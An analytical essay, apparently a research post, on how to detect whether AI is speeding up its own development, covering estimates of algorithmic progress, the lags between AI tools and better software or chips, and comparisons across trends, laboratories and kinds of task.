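Much of the later literature takes its figure from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), whose lead author was also Anson Ho. The study used a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size and the amount of data it learns from, and added terms for improvement over time. It found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved roughly every eight months, close to a threefold gain each year. The data ran from 2012 to 2023 and covered only pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. The study also assumed that every company has equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill, who co-authored the study of research compute and labour at four laboratories, argued that this assumption could make the estimate much too high or too low. Ho has since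 called the criticism potentially devastating.

The sixfold estimate by Ho and colleagues has a range from 1 to 50, mainly because the capability gained from extra compute differs across the three generations of Llama models it is based on. Llama 2 gives a growth rate of 4 times a year, and Llama 3.1 gives 20. The larger Llama 3.1 models gained less from their extra compute, so the method attributes more of the frontier's improvement to algorithms.

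MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing model falls. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. For a fixed level of capability, the analysis finds the models that reached it with less training compute than any model before them and fits a line through them. Repeating this for many levels with models from 2023 to 2025 gives a median gain of 16 times a year, or 60 times with a weighted average that relies on subjective weights. These figures include post-training. Developers can match an existing model with less compute partly by training on a stronger model's output. The progress of the strongest models themselves can be much slower.

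Fitting lines in this way also produces odd results when there are few models to fit. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI points out that at this rate, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, each year.

| What the estimate covers | Growth per year | Range | Growth if the pace doubled |
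|---|---|---|---|
| Compute needed in pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× | 9× |
| Progress of the strongest models beyond what compute explains | 6× | 1× to 50× | 36× |
| Compute needed to match an existing capability, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× (forecast for the next year) | 256× to 3,600× |

Most of the rise in the growth rates, from 3 to 6 to at least 16 in order of publication, could come from the change in what researchers measured rather than from algorithms improving faster. For pre-training and for the strongest models, a doubled pace would also fall within the range around the old estimate.

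Applying the same method to two periods would work better than these ranges suggest, because the largest source of error is the same in both. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the best models improve by about 0.55 units a year. Suppose training compute grows fivefold each year in both periods, and capability growth rises enough to double the residual calculated from the average of the three Llama generations. The residual would then rise by a factor of 2.2 using Llama 2 alone, and 1.8 using Llama 3.1 alone. The choice of generation greatly affects the estimated pace of algorithmic progress, but it would have much less effect on the estimated change in that pace.

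Individual models would still scatter around the trend. With the original Llama generation, Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms add 0.30 units of capability a year, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.48. A rate of 0.60 would lie outside that interval, but an estimate from only a year or so of new models would have a wider interval, which would probably overlap with the first.

AI may also have achieved much less than a doubling so far. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post from 2026, guesses that AI makes engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is only part of the work, research also needs compute, and algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress. On those figures, algorithmic progress is about 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast as it would be without AI, so a threefold gain in a year would become roughly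 fourfold. None of the estimates in the table is precise enough to distinguish a threefold gain from a fourfold one.

### Investment inside the residual

All these calculations assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest that this isn't true of some important methods. According to Epoch AI's account of the experiments, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than the older LSTM at a training scale of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16.

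In that range, each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the Transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM by about 2.6. If the pattern continued and training compute grew fivefold a year, that advantage would nearly double every year with no new ideas. If companies raised their spending until compute grew tenfold a year, the Transformer alone would supply a 2.6-fold annual gain. The residual would then grow faster because of investment, which the subtraction was supposed to remove.

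The paper credits most of the efficiency gains of the past decade to innovations that work better at larger scales. According to Epoch AI, most of the total came from two of them, the move from the LSTM to the Transformer and a later correction to the balance between a model's size and the amount of its training data. Most of the other innovations that the researchers tested gave the same saving at every scale. Together these saved less than a factor of 10, according to *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum.

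There are good reasons for caution about this result. The experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated to 10^23. They didn't test post-training, and they took the contribution of better data from earlier literature. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities had recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent methods can't explain.

Ho thinks better data explain much of the rest. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at his best guess of tenfold efficiency growth a year, it should be about a million times as efficient. Yet the designs of the two models are not very different. In one early demonstration of the savings data can produce, a small model that learned from a larger one kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. That result leaves out the compute used to train the larger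 model, so part of the apparent saving is again investment that the calculation missed. Ho is unsure whether data and scale together fully explain the measured growth.

If data are the main source of recent gains, a rise in the residual could well include AI's contribution, because AI can help to produce data. But companies also spend billions of dollars a year on data, and Cunningham and colleagues found almost no estimates of how that spending has grown. The residual could therefore rise because of spending increases that nobody outside the companies can see.

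### Two inputs that grew together

Even if we knew the residual exactly, and how many researchers and how much experiment compute each laboratory had, we would still need to know how labour and compute combine, because AI mainly adds labour. It is hard to learn this from past data because staff and chips both grew by a factor of roughly 2 to 3.3 a year. A comment on *Estimating the substitutability between compute and cognitive labor*, the forum version of Whitfill and Wu's paper, points out that their figures for research compute per employee have changed little since 2018.

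Very different theories make the same prediction when two inputs grow at the same rate. The table compares a year in which researchers and experiment compute both triple, as they have in the past, with a year in which AI multiplies research labour by ten while experiment compute stays fixed.

| How labour and compute combine | Research input when both triple | Research input when only labour grows, tenfold |
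|---|---|---|
| The scarcer input sets the limit | 3× | 1× |
| Labour counts for a third, compute for two-thirds | 3× | 2.2× |
| Labour counts for two-thirds, compute for a third | 3× | 4.6× |
| Either can fully replace the other | 3× | 5.5× |

The historical record would fit all four rows equally well, so we can't use it to determine whether ten times as much AI labour would speed up research more than fivefold or not at all. Companies should shift between compute and labour when their relative price changes, but Whitfill and Wu's two models gave conflicting results even though they used such changes.

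Training compute has also grown as methods have improved, but each Llama generation used a single training recipe, which let Ho and colleagues separate the two effects. No comparable data exist for research itself. Producing them would require a laboratory to run the same research programme several times with different amounts of labour and compute.

### Experiments that would separate them

In a 2025 Epoch AI article, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued that researchers should create this variation deliberately. In one experiment they proposed, a lab would randomly give some researchers larger compute budgets than others and compare how many improvements each group found. If the group with much less compute found nearly as many, a shortage of compute for experiments would only weakly limit AI systems doing research too. If that group found far fewer, extra AI labour would achieve little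 without more chips.

They also proposed testing whether methods discovered in small training runs still work in large ones. If so, a laboratory could learn most of what it needs from small experiments. Separate experiments would control which algorithms and data go into a model, to show how much of the measured progress comes from each.

Ho and Whitfill acknowledged that only a few organisations have enough compute to test methods at the largest scale. A trial would also be short, so it could exaggerate how much compute limits research. Researchers who suddenly lose most of their compute might do badly for a month but learn to design smaller experiments over a year.

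Cunningham and colleagues suggest a fuller version in which a laboratory randomises how many researchers and how much compute each team gets. Since that would be expensive, they also suggest replacing some of the human labour with AI labour. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled.

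The answers would distinguish between the rows of the table above. Suppose managers say that doubling both inputs would double their progress. If the scarcer input sets the limit, doubling only one would not speed up progress. If each counts in proportion to its share of spending, doubling researchers would multiply progress by 1.26 and doubling compute by 1.59, for a product of 2. A product above 2 would mean that one input can easily replace the other. But managers would be guessing about conditions they have never worked in, and the programmers in METR's 2025 experiment misjudged the effect of AI tools even after using them.

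## How long the effect takes to reach software and chips

Checking when a trend changed is an easier test of AI's effect than running an experiment inside a laboratory. A better AI research tool can't change a published trend until people have used it to develop something, finished the work and released the result. If we know roughly how long those steps take, we can rule out the tool as the cause of any change that came sooner. We can also tell which trends respond too slowly to reflect today's AI.

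### Three feedback loops

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three ways in which AI can help improve AI. In the software loop, AI develops better algorithms, better training data and better ways to use finished models. In the chip technology loop, it does the research and design work of chip designers such as Nvidia, manufacturers such as TSMC and equipment makers such as ASML. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run more chip factories.

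The loops that would take longest to show an acceleration are probably also the most likely to sustain one. Forethought puts the chance that fully automated software research would sustain an acceleration by itself at 50%, compared with about 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. It calls these numbers very rough.

A weaker feedback loop can have a larger effect than a stronger one if it repeats more often. If a software improvement takes six months to produce better AI researchers and a chip improvement takes three years, the software loop runs six times for each run of the chip loop. If each software loop makes AI 10% more effective, six make it 77% more effective, and a single generation of chips would have to bring the same gain to keep up.

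Forethought also expects companies to automate software research before chip research. AI laboratories have direct access to their own working methods and can generate the data needed to automate them. In chip manufacturing, much of the knowledge passes from one specialist to another, and researchers have to run many of their experiments in a factory. Circuit design is partly an exception, because engineers can check a new circuit on a computer before manufacture. AI has made its first measurable contributions to chips in this area.

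### From a better tool to a better model

A software improvement starts with experiments. If it changes how a model learns, the company then has to train a new model, which Forethought says takes about three months, and refine and test it before release. If the experiments take one month and the refinement and testing take two, the improvement would appear on a chart of released models about six months after researchers started using the tool. The company's own staff could benefit sooner, since they can use the model before the public does.

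Some improvements don't need a new training run. A company can change the fine-tuning of an existing model or the software around it, and Forethought thinks a company could implement and test some of these changes in a day. The gains can also be large. Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate that certain enhancements after training help as much as multiplying effective compute by 5 to 30. The lag for software is therefore typically several months, but it has no firm minimum.

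AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, gives an idea of how large the early effects were. Gemini language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the system builds on the most promising versions. It can work only on problems where a computer can check the answer. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication, a calculation that AI models perform constantly. This made one kernel, a small and heavily used routine, 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

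AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel used to train Gemini by 23%, which cut training time by 1% and so raised algorithmic efficiency by about 1%. If efficiency triples every year, it grows by 1% in 365 × log 1.01 / log 3 days, or just over three days, so the discovery put Gemini about three days ahead of where it would have been. The two percentages also imply that the kernel took up about 5% of the training time, so even eliminating that time would have gained little more than two weeks.

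It would take about 29 independent gains of this size in a year to raise efficiency growth from threefold to fourfold, and about 110 to double the pace. Google DeepMind reported a few other gains from AlphaEvolve. The system improved how Google assigns jobs to its computers, which recovers 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. That equals two days of growth if those resources grow as fast as the world's stock of AI chips, about 3.3-fold a year. AlphaEvolve also sped up another kernel by as much as 32.5%, but Google DeepMind did not report the effect on training time.

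The time AlphaEvolve saved may matter more than these gains. Google DeepMind says the system cut kernel optimisation from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. That would help engineers find later improvements sooner, but only if kernel optimisation was slowing them down. All of these figures come from Google DeepMind, which built the system.

### From a better tool to a better chip

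Hardware takes much longer. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, says that designing a cutting-edge AI chip takes a year or longer. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, said in Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’* that it usually takes 18 months to two years to get from the first detailed description of the circuits to tape-out, when the company sends the finished design for manufacture.

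A complex chip then typically takes another 9 to 12 months to enter production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Rubin GPU and Vera CPU taped out*. That assumes the first samples work. If they don't, a corrected version adds months and costs tens of millions of dollars.

Customers also need time to switch to a new chip. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up 20% of spending on AI chips in the last quarter of 2024, when they first appear in its data. Their share reached 60% two quarters later and 79% by the end of 2025. Adding six months for this switch gives 33 to 42 months from the start of design until a chip accounts for most spending.

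The chips that companies bought in 2026 therefore come largely from designs that began around 2023, when language models were mostly chat assistants that could write short pieces of code. If a new tool had doubled every chip designer's productivity at the start of 2026, the price-performance figures for that year would look almost the same, and the first chips designed with the tool from the beginning would dominate sales only around 2029. So an unbroken hardware trend is very weak evidence about what AI can do for chip design today.

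A tool can affect a chip sooner if engineers adopt it halfway through a design. A circuit change made just before tape-out could show up in sales after 15 to 18 months, because most of the design stage is already over. Such changes can save power or space, but by then the engineers have settled the overall design. The 2026 data could therefore include designs from 2023 with some late changes made using tools from 2024 and early 2025.

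Better chips take even longer to affect models, because companies have to install them in data centres and then train a model on them. They keep using older chips in the meantime. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. Even a sudden improvement in chips would therefore increase training compute gradually.

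The production loop has the longest lag, because a chip factory takes years to build and must then make the chips. Its effect would show up in the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. Epoch AI estimates that this total has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy chips after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth depends on TSMC, ASML and the makers of memory chips all expanding together, and memory was perhaps the tightest constraint in late 2025. If growth sped up in 2027, investment decisions made several years earlier would be a much more likely cause than robots speeding up production.

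### No break in the hardware trends so far

Better chip design should improve two hardware trends, price-performance and energy efficiency. Estimates of these trends vary, mainly because they cover different chips and periods.

| Measure | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Price-performance of all AI chips sold | 2023–2025 | 1.7 years (90% interval 1.4 to 2.3) |
| Price-performance across chip generations | since the early 2010s | about 2.5 years |
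| Energy efficiency of leading chips | estimate from 2024 | 2 years |
| Energy efficiency of leading chips | estimate from 2026 | 2.7 years |
| Energy efficiency of leading AI supercomputers | up to March 2025 | 2.4 years |

The estimated doubling time of price-performance probably fell from 2.5 years to 1.7 because the method changed. Epoch AI says the latest chips continue the older pattern. By Epoch's newer measure, Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, has about 37 times the price-performance of the P100 from 2016. That is an average doubling time of 1.7 years over nine years, the same as the recent figure. This comparison uses only two chips, but it supports the explanation because it gives no sign that progress was slower before language models.

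None of the estimates suggests that energy efficiency has started to improve faster either, though they differ too much to reveal a small change. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years. Epoch's 2026 overview repeats the 40% but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which corresponds to only 29% a year. It also reports that Nvidia's B200 (2024) does roughly three times as much computation per watt as the A100 (2020), which would mean doubling every 2.5 years. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that performance per watt in the largest systems grew 34% a year, almost entirely because of better chips.

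Energy efficiency is a better series to watch than price-performance, because prices depend on what buyers will pay as well as on chip design. If Nvidia launched its next chip at a third below the expected price, the chip's price-performance would be 50% higher, equal to a normal year's progress, with no improvement in the hardware. Epoch also prices Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what the companies pay to have them made, while its prices for Nvidia's chips include Nvidia's margin. Partly for this reason, one of Google's chips has about 2.5 times the price-performance of Nvidia's GB300. If Google's share of spending rose, the price-performance trend would steepen even if no chip got better.

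### AI in chip design

Companies have used AI in chip design for years, and the main suppliers of design software sold AI tools before language models became useful. In 2025 and 2026, companies began to publish results from using language models for this work. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit that engineers had already optimised heavily. The change passed checks that the circuit still worked correctly, and Google added it to a forthcoming version of its own AI chip, the TPU.

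A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the company was regularly using the system to design its next generation of TPUs, and that AlphaEvolve had taken two days instead of months to find better rules for what a chip keeps in its fast memory. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, said the circuit was part of the silicon of next-generation TPUs. The faster kernel had already shortened Gemini's training when Google DeepMind first announced AlphaEvolve, while the circuit, announced the same day, was still part of a coming generation of chips a year later. This fits the expected difference in delay between the software and chip loops, although Google DeepMind didn't report how much the circuit improved the chip.

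Nvidia has reported a much larger saving on one task, adapting its library of standard circuit parts to each new TSMC manufacturing process. This used to take eight engineers ten months, and one GPU can now do it overnight, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job*. But Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, said the company was still a long way from having AI design a chip by itself. He has also named design verification, or checking that a design is correct, as the bottleneck in the process, according to PC Gamer's *Not that we should be at all surprised*. If verification took ten months of an 18-month design, the design would still take ten months even if AI did everything else instantly.

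OpenAI offers the clearest evidence that AI can shorten a whole chip design. Its first chip, Jalapeño, runs trained models but does not train them. TechCentral's *OpenAI and Broadcom build a chip to rival Nvidia's Blackwell* reports that the design took roughly nine months, partly because engineers used AI for some of the work. Ho estimates that this is about half the usual time, but he also gave much of the credit to the engineers' skill. OpenAI designed only one specialised chip, with the experienced chip company Broadcom, and nobody knows how long the same team would have needed without AI. The chip also needed a revision, which reportedly improved performance per watt by up to 25%.

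In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its models had reduced the area of Jalapeño's vector unit by about 13% and of its matrix unit by about 10%. These units do most of the chip's arithmetic. The company had also worked with AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in graphics chips, on the circuits of a coming flagship GPU. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* reports a gain of up to 14% in a combined measure of power, performance and area. OpenAI described this as a year's worth of conventional improvement in under five months.

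If that gain applied to a whole chip and customers received all of it, it would equal about four months of growth in price-performance at 49% a year. OpenAI's comparison with a year of work can still hold, because circuit design supplies only part of the total improvement in chips, which also comes from new manufacturing processes. But 14% was the best result, it came from the company that sells the models, and the GPU wasn't yet on sale.

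Jalapeño also shows that the lag remains long even when the design is quick. OpenAI was using its o3-mini model on the project in early 2025 and had samples running in its laboratory by June 2026. It planned small deployments around the end of that year and a wider rollout in 2027, so large numbers of chips would arrive at least two years after the first use of AI. If every company could design a chip in nine months, the usual three years would fall only to about two, because manufacturing and the switch to new chips would take as long as before.

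### The predicted order of arrival

The lags give a rough timetable for any new tool. The table assumes that a tool useful for every kind of research appeared in January 2025 and that engineers adopted it immediately.

| Where AI helps | Remaining steps | Lag | When the effect would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to a finished model | Testing and release | days to weeks | early 2025 |
| Training methods | Experiments, training run, testing and release | about 6 months | mid-2025 |
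| Late changes to a chip | Manufacture and switch by customers | 15 to 18 months | mid-2026 |
| A whole chip design | Design, manufacture and switch by customers | about 3 years | late 2027 to mid-2028 |
| Factory construction | Building the factory, then making and selling chips | several years | later still |

In practice, the dates would be later because adoption takes time. At the start of 2026, OpenAI still spent at most 1% of its research compute on running coding models. Self-acceleration should therefore appear in algorithmic efficiency well before it appears in chips. If chip price-performance sped up first, AI would be an unlikely cause.

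The lags can also make an acceleration uneven. In one scenario that Forethought finds plausible, AI improves software about a thousandfold very quickly, then progress slows as ideas run out, and the slower chip loops take effect only later. A chart of capability would steepen, flatten and steepen again, and someone who looked at it during the flat stretch might conclude that the feedback had failed. Forethought expects AI to shorten the lags over time, so dates predicted from today's lags would be too late in a strong acceleration.

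### Changes that come too soon

The jump in chip price-performance after mid-2024 is an example of a false alarm. It came as AI coding tools were spreading through the industry, but the Blackwell chips behind it went on sale in late 2024. With the usual lags, their design would have begun between late 2021 and the summer of 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Older AI tools may have contributed to Blackwell, but the language models of 2024 could have affected at most the last details.

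Someone with data for 2025 alone could easily mistake the switch to Blackwell chips for a lasting rise in the growth rate. Blackwell offered a one-off gain over the chips it replaced, but customers bought the new chips gradually, so the gain looks like a year of faster growth. Growth should slow once nearly everyone has switched, until the next generation arrives.

For software, the same reasoning excludes much less. Suppose a company adopts a new AI tool in January and releases a much better model in February. If the model took three months to train, the training run began before the company had the tool. The tool can't have improved that run, but engineers might have used it for the fine-tuning or for the software around the model. To exclude AI's help completely, we would need to know which part of the work produced the gain.

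Outsiders may also have the wrong date for adoption. When Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, Google had been using the system's job-scheduling method for more than a year. An analyst who counted from the announcement would have ruled out AI as the cause of any change in 2024, although AI's work provided a small part of Google's computing capacity that year. Analysts need the date when researchers first used a tool, which often only the company has on record.

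## Comparing trends, laboratories and kinds of task

Even if we have the right adoption date, a capability trend could steepen because of chance, more investment, a new training method, training on tasks that resemble the benchmarks, or AI's help with research. We can't tell these causes apart from a single trend, because all five can steepen it in the same way. But each cause should also have other measurable effects. If companies built larger models, training compute should have grown faster too. If they trained for the benchmarks, the gain should be smaller on tests that nobody had seen before.

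Several clues together can be much stronger evidence than any one alone. Suppose a new method and help from AI seem equally likely to be the cause, and we then learn three facts, each twice as probable if AI was the cause as if the new method was. If the facts are independent, the odds become 8 to 1 in favor of AI, a probability of 89%. If all three follow from one event, such as a single unusually good model, they count as one fact, and the odds are only 2 to 1, or 67%.

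### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the prediction of each explanation if it alone caused the speed-up.

| Explanation | Growth of training compute | Algorithmic residual | Timing against AI adoption | Breadth across tasks | Differences between laboratories | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Unchanged | Jumps for one or two models | No relation | Often one benchmark only | Random | Fades as more models appear |
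| More investment | Usually rises | Rises slowly, through staff and experiments | Follows spending | Broad | Largest where spending rose most | Lasts while spending grows faster |
| New training method | Unchanged | Rises suddenly | Follows first use of the method | Strongest where the method works best | The first user leads and others follow | A jump, or a faster rate until the method is used up |
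| Training aimed at benchmarks | Unchanged | Seems to rise | No relation | Tested tasks and close relatives | Largest where a company targets the tests | Ends when the tests change |
| AI speeding research | Unchanged at first | Rises as AI use grows | Starts after adoption | May be narrow at first | Largest where AI is strongest and staff use it most | Grows while AI keeps improving |

Faster growth in training compute is the best sign of rising investment, but investment can rise without it, because a company can put new money into staff, data and experiments instead. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's speed-up. Other forms of investment could still have caused the speed-up.

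The residual is less useful for telling the last three explanations apart, because all of them raise it. If training for benchmarks raises a model's score by five points with no extra compute, the gain shows up in the residual as better algorithms, even if the model is no better at anything outside the tests.

Most of a new method's effect should appear within a few model generations of its first use, whereas AI's contribution should rise as researchers use it more. That use has been growing very quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026) reports that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about once a month. When spending doubles every month, the latest three months account for seven-eighths of all the spending so far. Any effect from these agents should therefore be concentrated in the most recent models, and a speed-up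 that began a year earlier needs another cause.

Spending is a poor measure of useful work, though, and doubling it probably produces much less than double the results. The table also cannot separate AI's help from a new method that AI helped to find.

### Trends that move together

If AI were speeding up everything from algorithms to chips, several trends should rise above their usual paths together. But trends moving together is not enough to show that AI is the cause, as the example below illustrates. It gives the yearly growth of two series as a percentage above or below their usual growth.

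| Year | Capability scores | AI chip sales |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −15% | −15% |
| 2 | −25% | −25% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | +25% | +15% |
| 5 | +15% | +25% |

The correlation between the columns is 0.94, where 1 would mean they move in perfect step, but AI has no effect in this example. Investors were cautious in the first two years, which lowered the growth of both series by 20%, and enthusiastic in the last two, which raised it by 20%. The remaining variation of five points up or down is particular to each series. If we subtract the effect of investment, the correlation is exactly zero.

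We could tell the same story with AI tools in place of investors, and the numbers would not change. In general, when a cause affects two series equally and their own scatter is independent and of the same size, the correlation is

V_shared / (V_shared + V_own),

where *V* stands for variance, a measure of how much something fluctuates. A high correlation means that the shared cause is large compared with the scatter. Nothing in the formula depends on what the cause is. Two unrelated series that drift slowly can also stay above their trends for the same few years by coincidence, which makes a correlation over five points weaker still.

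Subtracting the effect of investment works in the example because we know exactly how large it is. In reality, better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips, so subtracting all the effects of investment would also subtract some of the effects of AI.

The order in which trends speed up also helps show the cause. In an investment boom, companies order chips first, then train larger models, and capability rises last. If AI speeds up the research, algorithmic efficiency should rise first, followed by capability, revenue and finally chip purchases. In the example, capability and chip sales speed up in the same year, which fits neither order well.

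Expectations can reverse the order, however. A company that expects AI to transform its research may buy chips a year in advance, so spending rises first even though AI is the reason for it. Once revenue from better models pays for larger ones, spending and model improvements each follow the other, so only the beginning of the sequence is informative.

### Laboratories with more and less help from AI

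Another approach is to compare groups that AI should have affected by different amounts. Economists' standard method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the less affected group from the change in the more affected group, which removes anything that affected both equally.

Suppose laboratory A has the strongest internal models and its researchers use them for everything, while the other laboratories have weaker ones. A's capability score used to rise by 14 points a year and now rises by 26. The other laboratories' scores also used to rise by 14 points a year and now rise by 18. If an investment boom added four points a year everywhere, subtracting the others' four-point increase from A's twelve-point increase removes the boom's effect and leaves eight points a year for A's better AI.

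This is convincing only if A would otherwise have changed as much as the others did, and there are good reasons to doubt that. A laboratory with the best models tends to attract more customers and capital and better staff, so the eight points would include the effect of its extra investment. A laboratory that starts behind can also grow quickly by adopting methods that its competitors already use. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up falls from nearly double to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. The gap between the two figures could be due to a larger effect of AI at Anthropic or to catching up. Observers still dispute why the laboratories sped up at different dates.

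Ideas that spread between laboratories cause the opposite error. Researchers change jobs and publish papers, and developers can train on the output of a competitor's model. If the other laboratories copied half of what A's AI discovered, their pace would rise from 14 points to 22 instead of to 18. The difference would shrink from eight points to four, and an analyst would wrongly attribute the other four to the investment boom.

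Copying can eventually hide the effect completely. If the others copy everything A does with a six-month delay, their trend has the same slope as A's after the first six months, and comparing the two slopes gives an effect of zero. The gap between the scores would still show that A had sped up, because six months' progress would have grown from 7 points to 13, but it would not show why.

Real delays may be about this short. On Epoch's index of hacking skills, the best model that anyone can download, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. That lag is for finished models in one field, and research methods may spread faster or slower.

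Every large laboratory uses coding agents, so the eight points also measure only what A gains from having better AI than its competitors, which could be much less than the total gain from AI.

Comparing teams within one company that adopted agents early with those that adopted them late would avoid some of these problems, since the teams share a budget and most of their methods. But the early adopters probably do the work that is easiest to automate, and only the company has the records. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists internal productivity figures, logs of code changes and analyses of the research process as the most informative data, all of which are private.

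### Tasks that are easy or hard to check

AI agents learn and work best on tasks where a computer can check the result, such as writing a program that must pass tests. If AI is speeding up its own development, its performance might therefore improve first on these tasks.

Cunningham and colleagues explain how such a split could persist. They distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research, so algorithms could improve faster and faster while models got better at most other work no faster than before. They call this division a strong simplification and think it more plausible that a narrow acceleration would cover easily checked work in general, including much of mathematics and coding.

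A speed-up confined to coding and mathematics could be an early sign that AI is speeding up its own development, but reinforcement learning with automatically marked answers would produce the same pattern, and so would training aimed at benchmarks in those subjects. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found faster progress on three measures dominated by the two subjects, though not on a fourth that gives models few attempts and no outside tools. It notes that laboratories had deliberately targeted both subjects.

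AI could be speeding up its own development even if it does poorly on tasks that are hard to check. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports preliminary evidence from two case studies that agents cannot yet carry out open-ended research by themselves. The paper notes that this might not settle whether AI is speeding up research, since progress may not require full automation or may not depend on the skills tested.

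Comparing kinds of research would probably be more useful than comparing kinds of task. Cunningham and colleagues suggest recording which types of algorithm gain most from AI's help. If AI is causing the acceleration, work that is quick to check, such as speeding up a kernel, should accelerate before work on new model designs. Training for benchmarks doesn't make a kernel faster, and general investment should help both kinds of work, so this comparison would rule out two other explanations that comparing tasks does not.

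Comparing kinds of task also has weaknesses. Some algorithms have little room to improve. A kernel that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can at most double in speed, so its progress would soon slow however much AI helped. And if agents took over writing kernels, the engineers who used to write them could move to model design. Both kinds of work would then speed up, and the difference between them would understate AI's effect.

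### Todd's four indicators

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Claude Mythos Preview followed two months later with much stronger hacking skills. In the spring of 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd asked in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* whether this was the beginning of a feedback loop. He examined benchmark scores, revenue, researchers' productivity and the price of compute.

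**Benchmark scores.** On the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, Mythos made about six months of progress in two months. Outside estimates of its score on Epoch's index put it on the existing trend. Todd guessed that the results differed because Anthropic's index contained more coding tasks. A reader pointed out that the outside estimates were Anthropic's data converted to Epoch's scale, so that Mythos could be compared with models from OpenAI and Google. If so, Mythos was above Anthropic's trend but in line with the industry's, as would be expected if Anthropic were catching up.

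Todd considered four explanations. First, Mythos could be a fluke. Second, Anthropic could have used far more training compute than usual. Mythos's price was about five times higher, which suggested that the model was about five times larger. Third, models might be learning general skills, such as planning and correcting their own mistakes, that carry over from tasks lasting weeks to tasks lasting months. A reader objected that being able to finish a task of several weeks doesn't make a junior programmer ready to direct a project of several years. Fourth, AI might have made Anthropic's researchers much more productive. Todd thought the first two explanations were the most plausible.

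Results for the next public model, Claude Opus 4.7, supported Todd's view. Anthropic reported that it scored about one point above the old trend line, within the margin of error, whereas Mythos Preview had scored 5.8 points above it, or roughly five months of growth. Todd also wanted to see Mythos's time horizon, which he expected to be about 40 hours at 50% success and 6 hours at 80%. METR could establish only that the 50% horizon of an early version was at least 16 hours, because its tasks don't reliably measure longer horizons.

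Todd had asked whether the next one or two large releases would also be above trend, and the answer depended on later models that he could not have seen. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the public models alone were still consistent with a single jump at Mythos and no change in pace afterwards, but Anthropic's unreleased models ruled this out. With those models included, METR estimated that the AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

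**Revenue.** Todd likes revenue as a benchmark because it is hard to game. The leading companies' total revenue, excluding Google's Gemini because its revenue is hard to separate from the rest of the company's, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. Most of the acceleration came from Anthropic's growing share of the total. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total would have sped up even if neither company had grown faster than before. Anthropic did exceed its own trend in the first quarter, when its revenue tripled, an annualised growth rate of 81-fold. Todd doubted that this could last, because there was not enough compute to serve the demand.

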